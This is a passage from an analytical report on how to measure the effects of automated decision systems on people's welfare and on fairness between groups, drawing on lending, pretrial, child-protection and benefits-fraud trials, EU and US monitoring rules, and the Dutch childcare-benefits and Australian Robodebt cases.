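
The evidence by group is much weaker. The gain seemed larger for unemployed people and people with low credit scores. Taken at face value, the difference was big enough to close the gap in well-being between unemployed and employed applicants. But it was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

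There are also reasons to be cautious about the main result. Only about 3% of the people in the trial completed the survey and entered the analysis. The researchers adjusted for differences in response between the two arms, but this cannot rule out that satisfied borrowers were more willing to respond. Three months may also be too short for debts to cause problems, and 23% of the borrowers in the sample had already defaulted at least once. In a review of digital credit, Blumenstock, Park and Robinson find little evidence that it consistently makes borrowers better off, although no study they cover found a statistically significant harm.

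### A pretrial score in Wisconsin and Utah

Judges keep the final say over pretrial release, so researchers have randomised whether the judge sees a risk score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that they believe was the first of its kind in a real criminal court. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA with a recommendation only when the number was even.

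The paper covers 1,891 people from the first year of the trial. Its published counts give these shares released on a signature bond, which means a promise to return to court with no money to pay:

| | People | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 79.0% | 91.8% | +12.8 |
| White women | 246 | 79.1% | 79.4% | +0.3 |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71.3% | 70.1% | −1.2 |
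| White men | 757 | 75.9% | 73.4% | −2.4 |
| All | 1,891 | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 |

Imai and colleagues found some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found little effect on racial differences. A much smaller share of non-white women had to pay bail with the score (6 of 73) than without it (17 of 81), but these counts are small, and comparing enough subgroups will eventually produce a difference like that by chance.

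*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. The score changed some decisions. For example, among defendants whose PSA rating for new crime was 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But the score made no significant difference to new crime (28% with the score and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Of these outcomes, days in jail comes closest to measuring defendants' welfare. The summary of the results doesn't report a finding on the gap between men and women.

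Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have predicted risk well in Dane County, and bail may have made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little misconduct by helping judges set bail, but it could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

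Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use data from the same trial to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or sets bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Because of selective labels, nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions. But randomisation makes the share of people who would behave well if released, q, the same on average in both arms. The share with unnecessary bail is q minus the share whom the judge released and who behaved well. When one arm is subtracted from the other, q cancels out:

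change in error rate = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved well)

In the 2020 counts, 22.4% of defendants without the score were released and then committed a new crime, and 52.4% were released and committed none. With the score, the shares were 21.3% and 53.1%. The score therefore reduced errors by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change, using slightly updated data.

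The score never decided alone in the trial, so its errors can only be bounded. The score recommended bail more often than the judge set it, and the bounds show that always following the score would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white defendants. The judge alone did better than the score alone even if an unnecessary bail decision counted only about a third as much as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. Recommendations from Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, were also harsher than the judge's decisions, though that is weak evidence about current models.

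A larger trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, had a different result. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the score recommended. They released 18% of defendants without bail when they didn't see the score and about 24% when they did. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad bail is compared with a new crime, and on how much weight to give to imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested without it. The more harmful bail is assumed to be, the more often the analysis favours showing judges the score. The paper's main comparisons pool all defendants, so they don't show which groups gained.

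The same score had almost no effect on the overall release rate in one place and raised it by about five points in another. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A child-protection score in Colorado

The trial with the best evidence on welfare by group comes from child protection. US agencies receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect a year and can't investigate them all. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which families to visit. A tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being taken into foster care within two years. The teams could consult the tool for a random half of households, and did so in at least 73%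 of those cases.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A household stayed in the same arm if someone reported it again, which matters because many families are reported repeatedly. A similar trial elsewhere randomised by team and day, so the tool could be used on families in its comparison group the next time someone reported them.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Their main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs.

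| Outcome | Effect of giving workers the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.07 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for other children. The teams didn't investigate more families, and they didn't simply pick those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved the teams from searching through family history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The evidence for a benefit is reasonably good but not overwhelming. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method for combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. A plain count of relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

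In the comparison arm, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The estimated gaps between these groups and other children were 50% to 80% smaller with the tool. If these estimates are right, the tool was an improvement by the standards of equality, priority and maximin, since every group improved and the worse-off groups improved most. But none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to a software error.

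The paper also includes a Bayesian analysis, which starts by treating every effect on a gap, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, as equally likely and then updates on the data. In most cases, this makes it unlikely that the tool widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. The conclusion for race is less certain because only 170 of the children were Black.

The hospital index doesn't capture the intrusion and trauma that investigations can cause. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. The researchers detected no rise in harm among these Black children, but they could have missed a real increase because the group was so small.

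### Surveys and digital traces

Surveys are expensive, so evaluators have good reason to look for substitutes, but the choice of measure can affect what they conclude. In the Colorado trial, the agency's own records showed no significant change in how often people reported the children again or in how many went into foster care. An evaluator with only those records might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

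A cash-transfer programme in Togo provides a more direct test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government wanted to send money to 60,000 of the country's poorest people but had no ordinary poverty data to find them, so it used a model that estimated poverty from mobile phone records. According to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022), an evaluation found that this method reached the poorest people more effectively than choosing recipients by place or occupation.

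Aiken and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, tested whether phone records could also measure the effects of cash transfers. In a randomised trial of the transfers, surveys showed improvements in food security, mental health and self-rated economic position. Welfare estimates from phone data did not show similar gains, probably because phone use can distinguish richer from poorer people across a country but does not track changes over a few months among people who are all poor.

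A proxy generally gives the right effect only if the programme changes the proxy as much as the change in welfare would imply. Someone who eats better may make no more calls, so the benefit would not appear in the phone data. Phone data could also overstate the benefit, because a payment sent by phone may itself change how people use their phones. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) examines whether mobile transfers affect how people share phones. When people share a phone, its records combine several people's use.

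A lender that infers borrowers' welfare from their phones or bank balances could make the same mistakes. It could reduce the risk by surveying a random subset of people in both arms of the trial and checking that the proxy and the survey answers give similar estimates of the effect. A proxy that predicts who is poor may still mismeasure how the lender's decisions change people's welfare.

### Cost and consent

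Randomising access to a score can be very cheap. In Dane County, randomising by the last digit of the case number required only a clerk and a printer. Most of the expense comes from following people up afterwards. In Nigeria, each person who completed the survey received airtime worth about $9.50, while the average first loan was $15.

Random lending also harms some of the people it is meant to help. In the running example, 21 of the 35 extra borrowers in group B default. A lender could reduce the harm by making the loans small, or by choosing at random only among applicants just below the cutoff, though the second option would teach it nothing about the other applicants. For cases where places are scarce, Liu and colleagues describe a "tie-breaking" design, in which a lottery decides among people at the threshold of eligibility. This seems easy to defend, because the agency would have to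 turn some of them away anyway.

Consent is a harder problem. The Nigerian researchers asked people for informed consent to the phone survey, but only after the lender had randomised their loan applications. In Colorado, families whom the teams decide not to visit often never learn that anyone reported them, so asking for their consent would have changed what happened to them. In the PSA trials, defendants were deliberately not told whether the judge had the score, because those who knew might behave differently, and the score would then affect outcomes by a route other than the judge's decision. But a court can tell everyone that a trial is under way without telling them which arm they are in.

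The case for individual consent seems weaker when the agency could lawfully adopt either procedure for everyone without asking them, and nobody knows which is better. It is stronger when a trial treats people in a way the organisation expects to hurt them, such as by lending to people who will probably default. The law may rule out some comparisons. Grimon and Mills could not include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone.

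Skipping a trial also carries a risk, since the organisation may impose an untested procedure on everyone. Dane County stopped randomising at the end of 2019. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The final results came four years later and showed no benefit.

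### Who would have benefited

Even a perfect trial leaves some questions open. One is what share of the people in each group who would benefit from a system's help receive it, which matters to anyone who thinks a just system helps those people. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, show that neither experiments nor ordinary records can identify this share without further assumptions, because nobody is observed under both decisions.

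Suppose a trial of job training includes equal numbers of two kinds of jobseeker. A person benefits if they would be in work with training but not without it.

| | In work with training | In work without training | Share who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work | 60% | 50% | 10% to 50% |
| No recent work | 50% | 30% | 20% to 50% |

Among people with recent work, training may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. If the service trains only people without recent work, it reaches between 29% (20 out of 70) and 83% (50 out of 60) of the people training would help. Two groups with these same trial results could differ by up to 55 points in this share, and a larger trial would not narrow the range.

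Kallus and Zhou prove that the share is identified if training never harms anyone. In the example it would then be 67%. This assumption, called monotonicity, is sometimes reasonable, but training could harm some people by leaving them less time to look for work. In the Swiss data discussed earlier, job search programmes seemed to increase long-term unemployment on average, which they could do only by harming some people. Kallus and Zhou also give bounds that allow for limited harm. If training harmed at most 5% of each kind of jobseeker, the share in the example would be between 57% and 71%.

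Lending at random identifies the share of would-be repayers whom a lender approves, because that share depends only on what applicants would do with a loan. Arguments about bail often depend on how the same person would act under two different decisions, and a trial shows each person's behaviour under only one. As Liu and colleagues explain, critics say that bail jails poor people who would have behaved well anyway, while supporters say that it deters misconduct. The estimate that bail would deter about 5% of defendants in Dane County must therefore rest on assumptions that randomisation doesn't supply.

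Most of the justice metrics discussed so far don't require such claims. Measuring welfare in each arm is enough to calculate the gap between the averages, the share of people who have enough, and the welfare of the worst-off 5% under each procedure. Only someone who thinks that helping one person does not make up for harming another would also need to know how many individuals ended up worse off.

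### Gains at other people's expense

A trial can also mislead if helping one person harms another. Suppose 500 of 1,000 jobseekers are chosen at random to get training. A year later, 300 of them are in work, compared with 250 of the other 500, so the trial shows a gain of 10 percentage points. But there may be only 550 jobs available, in which case 275 people in each group would have found work without any training. In that case, the training shifted 25 jobs from the untrained group to the trained group and did not increase total employment.

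Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work made it harder for others to find it. They first randomised the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local areas, then randomised who got the offer. This let them compare people without the offer in areas where many others had it with similar people in areas where nobody did. After eight months, people with the offer were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers without the offer, especially where jobs were scarce.

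Grimon and Mills looked for a similar effect in Colorado, where attention to one family could have meant less for another. Children in the comparison group did not fare significantly worse on days when the tool was available for a larger share of cases. Grimon and Mills describe this as reassuring, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

Displacement matters especially when comparing groups, because the people who lose may be in a different group from those who gain. If the trained jobseekers in the example came mostly from group R and the others mostly from group B, the service would be moving jobs from B to R. A trial within group R alone would not measure B's losses.

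## Official monitoring, inquiries and follow-up of affected people

Most of the trials described so far happened because researchers wanted to run them and an organisation agreed. The law could instead require organisations to collect evidence about the people their systems affect. European and American rules now require some monitoring, but mostly of whether a system works as intended. In the Netherlands and Australia, where automated systems contributed to serious harm, much of the evidence about the affected families came from inquiries, courts and the families themselves.

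### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists many of the decisions discussed here as high-risk, including credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, hiring, and some uses in policing and the courts. Most duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

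The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. A bank that builds its own credit score is both. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider of credit scores could probably do this by tracking predictions and repayments, without learning whether the loans left anyone better off.

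Article 72 formally applies already, but it seems to have little practical force for Annex III systems before December 2027. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it took effect when the Act became generally applicable, on 2 August 2026 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check.

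The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the 2026 regulation makes it voluntary. The template could still suggest that providers measure outcomes for affected groups, but providers could leave this out of their plans.

Under Article 26, deployers must themselves monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. They must also tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, which may help those people complain. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

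Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, which is a short time for studying welfare. The Swiss study of jobseekers needed 12 months of follow-up to identify long-term unemployment, and the Kenyan loan survey took place at least a year and a half after people opened their accounts. Deleting the logs after six months could make either kind of study impossible. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue for longer.

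Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an assessment of welfare. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score people's creditworthiness, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. Deployers must update it if circumstances change, but they don't have to find out afterwards whether the harm occurred.

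| Rule | What it calls for | Performance, incidents or welfare | Practical start for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | Data on the system's performance and compliance | Performance | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Monitoring of the system's operation, logs and incident reports | Performance and incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | A forecast of harm to affected groups | Expected harm, without follow-up | 2 December 2027 |
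| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4a | Nothing, but permits the use of sensitive data | None | July 2026 |

Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. If a system is on the market before the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but an unchanged credit-scoring system at a private bank could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

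Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner for a death. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrongful discrimination could count. But the provider has to report only after establishing a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This rule works better for a sudden failure than for a small increase in harm across many people. If a score raised the eviction rate among 10,000 refused applicants from 2% to 3%, it would cause 100 more evictions, but nobody could tell which 100 of the 300 evicted people would otherwise have kept their homes. As of July 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on these reports.

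### Permission to use sensitive data

An organisation can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

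To use sensitive data to correct bias, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also control access, record its reasons, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For systems newly covered by the permission, the bias must also be likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article mentions feedback loops, like the one in predictive policing, as a particular concern.

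This makes some audits possible that would otherwise be legally doubtful, but it is a weak basis for research on welfare. Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias, and it isn't clear that a five-year study of borrowers' incomes would qualify. It also doesn't allow the organisation to pass the data to anyone else, so a bank that wanted a statistics office to link borrowers' ethnicity to tax records would need another legal basis. The part that extends the permission expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so an organisation can avoid finding out.

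### American rules and the missing metrics

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to monitor high-impact AI for performance and possible adverse effects. These could include effects on welfare, but the memorandum doesn't set a common way to measure them. It doesn't cover private lenders or state courts.

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories, the last of which covers whether a system promotes "human flourishing". In that category, they found no settled way to define beneficial effects on people. Participants asked how to define impact and how to tell whether some groups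 suffer more adverse events than others.

The report is mainly about generative AI, such as chatbots, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is for loans and benefits. A chatbot may help one person with homework and another with a divorce, and it is hard to choose one outcome to represent both. An employment service can at least start with employment and income. The Colorado child-protection trial used hospital visits, and the Nigerian loan trial used a survey of well-being. None of these measures covers everything that matters, but organisations can use them without waiting for a perfect one.

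Other findings apply to both kinds of system. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a model often arrive late, are expensive or never become available, which is the selective labels problem. Long-term tracking adds expense, and companies have little incentive to publish bad results. Some harms are spread over thousands of people and may not be visible in any individual case, so an incident database would miss them.

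### A fraud model for British benefits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about one of its models than most agencies have about theirs. The machine-learning model scores the fraud risk of requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can use to cover bills until their first payment. Staff review the requests it rates as high risk, without being told that the model chose them.

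The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024, which became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee, drawing on the charity's evidence, criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analyses of bias.

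The resulting assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer each group's requests, and how likely those referrals were to be "correct", meaning that staff then refused the advance. All its figures are relative to a comparison group, which in the table is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows, and UK nationals, single claimants and people who reported no illness for the others. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often each group's requests led to a mistaken referral relative to the comparison group, assuming that half of the comparison group's referrals were correct.

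| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct | Mistaken referrals per request, if half are correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.46 |
| People reporting an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

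If c is the share of referrals that are correct in the comparison group, and a and b are the figures in the second and third columns, the last column is

a × (1 − b × c) / (1 − c)

The department published relative figures rather than c itself, so the 50% is only an illustration. But some conclusions hold whatever c is. When b is below 1, the result is always greater than a. Requests from people aged 55 to 65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to lead to a mistaken referral as requests from people aged 35 to 44. (The model was 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

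The department plans to retrain the model because it referred some age groups and non-UK nationals more often without being right more often. The department was satisfied with the result for couples because they were referred less often and their referrals were less often correct. This seems too generous, since the model referred couples almost as often as single people, but couples' referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct, couples' requests were more likely than single people's to be referred by mistake. Checking only whether the two disparities point in the same direction can miss this.

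Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's optional questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability. The department required a response rate of at least 70%, since the people who answer may differ from those who don't. This precaution is reasonable, but it means nobody can tell from the assessment whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

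The department found that the median high-risk request that staff approved took one day longer to pay than a request that no fraud control had flagged. It considers this effect minimal, and for most people it probably is. But people ask for an advance because they need money quickly, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest payments took. The assessment also includes no follow-up of people whose requests staff refused. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025), puts their number at about 7,000 over three years and the direct saving at less than £5 million. If 5% of those refusals were wrong, 350 people went without money they were entitled to, and some of them may have missed rent or meals.

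The department sends staff random samples of the requests that the model rates as low risk and high risk. Fraud was 2.9 times as common among high-risk requests as in the combined sample. Like lending to a random selection of refused applicants, checking low-risk requests can reveal what the model misses. With enough cases, the department could use the sample to compare error rates between groups, and a short survey of the same people could show how much a delay or refusal harmed them.

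Outside scrutiny has continued but has added little evidence about welfare. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* uses internal documents to report disparities in several pilot models too. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into concerns about nationality. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA sought assurances from the department and took no further action. In July 2026, the department also sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

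### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to avoid bias in its Smart Check model before deployment. The model scored applications for welfare benefits to help decide which ones needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a joint investigation published in June 2025.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city's developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and the gap in the tests largely disappeared. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, Dutch nationals and women were instead more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also not clearly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

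A result like this could have several causes. A model learns from past investigations, which cover only the people officials chose to investigate. New applicants may also differ from earlier ones. Some of the change could be chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in any one group. Whatever the cause, Amsterdam was right to run a live test, because a fairness result from historical data is only a prediction about live use.

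In the pilot, the city also compared the model with the caseworkers it might have replaced, which is the comparison needed to estimate the effect of deploying it. The city counted flags and errors, but a full study of welfare would also have measured how investigations affect applicants, for example whether they delay payment or lead eligible people to give up.

### How the Dutch and Australian harms came to light

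In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade and ordered them to repay their childcare allowances, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a risk model to choose applications for review, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years obtaining files. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways. That December, a parliamentary committee that had questioned officials and ministers under oath reported an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned a month later.

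Compensation files then added a record of individual cases. Nearly 70,000 parents came forward, and reviewers have recognised more than half of them as victims. The files can show how much money the authority demanded without good reason, but they are less useful for measuring how the demand affected a family. Recognised parents generally received at least €30,000, whether they had lost a few thousand euros or their home, so the payment is a poor measure of the harm.

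Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The program spread the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although the person owes nothing.

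People then had to prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A later class action established that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

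The commission relied heavily on testimony. Former recipients described panic, shame and debt, and two mothers spoke about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Testimony can show how a decision causes harm, including harms nobody had thought to measure, and can link a particular letter to what a person said and did after receiving it. It can't show how common each harm was, because the people who testify are not a random sample.

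Official figures showed that 2,030 people died after receiving a Robodebt notice between July 2016 and October 2018. This number was widely quoted, but without a comparison group it doesn't show whether the notices raised the death rate. Among 500,000 people with a death rate of 0.2% a year, about 2,000 would die in two years without the notices. If the notices caused another 50 deaths, the total would barely change. Estimating the effect would require data on similar people who received no notice, or who received one later.

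### Did the Dutch affair cause children to be taken into care?

The Netherlands attempted a comparison of this kind for one of the most serious alleged harms, the removal of children from their homes. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, can link records on income, households, health and child protection for the whole population. In 2021 it linked the tax authority's list of recognised victims to child-protection records and found that 1,115 of the victims' children had been placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020. A later count, which covered another year and more recognised parents, was 1,675.

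These counts caused an outcry, but they measure welfare levels, not the affair's effect. Affected parents tended to have low incomes, and many were single, so some of their children might have been placed in care anyway. In November 2022 the office therefore published a comparison that matched affected families with families that had similar recorded characteristics but were not on the list. Affected families had more child-protection measures than the average Dutch family, but the office found no evidence that the affair had made such measures more likely.

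Critics disputed how the office had chosen the comparison families and dated the start of the harm. The timing matters because debt was one of the main ways the affair could lead to a child's removal. Suppose 4% of affected families had a child-protection measure, compared with 3% of families that were similar before the affair. If researchers match families on debts measured after the tax authority began demanding money, they will compare affected families with others that got into serious debt for different reasons. The rate among those families could also be 4%, and the researchers would then find no effect. Matching on information from before the harm avoids this, but the authority may have first stopped a family's allowance before the date of the first letter in its file.

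The comparison group may also have included victims who had not come forward. If the true rates were 4% for victims and 2% for other families, and a quarter of the comparison families were unrecognised victims, the comparison group's rate would be 2.5%, and the apparent difference would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.5. This alone wouldn't erase a large effect, but when outcomes are rare it could make a real effect harder to detect.

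The study is still much better evidence about the average effect on child-protection measures than the raw counts were, and it makes a large average effect less likely. But it can't rule out that the affair led to the removal of particular children or delayed the return of some children to their families. It also doesn't cover divorce, illness, homelessness or fear of the authorities. Individual files and interviews are better suited to some of these questions, and Statistics Netherlands could study others with the same registers.

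### Harm from the model and harm from the policy

The risk model was only one part of the Dutch affair, which people often describe as a failure of an algorithm. The tax authority had long followed an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents could have to repay a whole year's allowance because of a small mistake or a missing payment. Staff also investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers, without needing a model to pick them.

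The same distinction matters for any system that selects people for a harsh procedure. Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 claims from groups R and B and finds a small error in 10% of them. It reviews 600 claims from B with the model, but would review 300 without it. Each error costs the family €10,000 under the harsh rule and €500 under a proportionate one. The table shows total losses in B.

| | Proportionate rule | Harsh rule |
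|---|---|---|
| Without the model (300 reviews in B) | €15,000 | €300,000 |
| With the model (600 reviews in B) | €30,000 | €600,000 |

Deploying the model costs group B an extra €300,000 under the harsh rule and €15,000 under the proportionate one. It shifts these losses from group R without changing the total, because the agency reviews 1,000 claims and finds the same number of errors with or without the model. Replacing the proportionate rule with the harsh one raises total losses from €50,000 to €1 million.

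There is no single correct way to divide B's losses between the two causes. From the cell with the lowest loss, adding the model alone costs B €15,000 and adding the harsh rule alone costs €285,000. Adding both costs €585,000, so a further €285,000 arises only when they are combined. An inquiry into how much of the harm was "due to the algorithm" should therefore state what it assumes about the rest of the policy.

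Nobody has published a reliable estimate of this kind for the Dutch case. Making one would be hard because it would require knowing which parents the model selected, which of them staff would have selected anyway, and what would have happened under a milder rule. On the available evidence, the recovery rule explains why a review could ruin a family, and the model helps explain whom the authority reviewed and why some groups faced a higher risk.

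Robodebt is different because automation greatly increased the number of people affected. A clerk who averaged someone's income would have produced the same false debt as the program, so the error lay in the method. But staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and under the scheme the department started about that many reviews a week. It also stopped asking employers for the missing details and left recipients to obtain them. Although the program was simple, deploying it therefore probably had a very large effect compared with the old procedure.

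### Who is missing from complaints and claims

Complaints are inexpensive to collect and can reveal problems that dashboards weren't designed to find. But they come from people who know that something went wrong, think that complaining will help, and have the time and confidence to do it. Someone refused an advance in Britain, for example, may not know that a model was involved. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people won't report problems if the process is too burdensome or they don't know it exists.

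People accused of fraud may also want no further contact with the agency that accused them. Others have moved abroad, died, or paid the money back because they assumed the government must be right. Children and former partners can suffer from a debt that was never in their name. Some people are missing even from the agency's files because they stopped claiming benefits after hearing what had happened to others.

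This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose an agency sends repayment demands to 6,000 people in group R and 4,000 in group B. In R, 500 people object and the agency upholds 300 of the objections. In B, 300 object and it upholds 200. Upheld objections are 5% of demands in both groups, so the groups appear to have suffered equally.

Now suppose that an independent team checks the files of 400 randomly chosen people in each group who never objected. It finds 8 wrongful demands in R (2%) and 40 in B (10%). The estimated totals are then:

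Group R: 300 + 2% × 5,500 = 410, or 6.8% of demands

Group B: 200 + 10% × 3,700 = 570, or 14.3% of demands

The rate of wrongful demands is about twice as high in B as in R. The upheld claims did not show this because they covered only about 35% of the wrongful demands in B (200 of 570), against 73% in R (300 of 410). The margin of error on the 10% is about 3 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The check required 800 files, whereas a compensation scheme may eventually have to review tens of thousands.

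Such a check requires a list of everyone who received the decision. Australian officials had one in their debt records and used it to repay people who had never complained. The Dutch recovery scheme depended much more on parents coming forward, which is partly why the number of affected children kept changing. An agency that keeps a complete list can also interview a random sample of the people on it to learn about effects on their lives that tax and health registers don't record. It can link the rest to those registers, which would include people who would never answer an interviewer.

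## From group outcomes to a judgement about justice

Suppose an evaluator has estimated everyone's income under an automated system and under the procedure it replaced. To judge which is more just, the evaluator still has to make several choices, some of which can reverse the answer.

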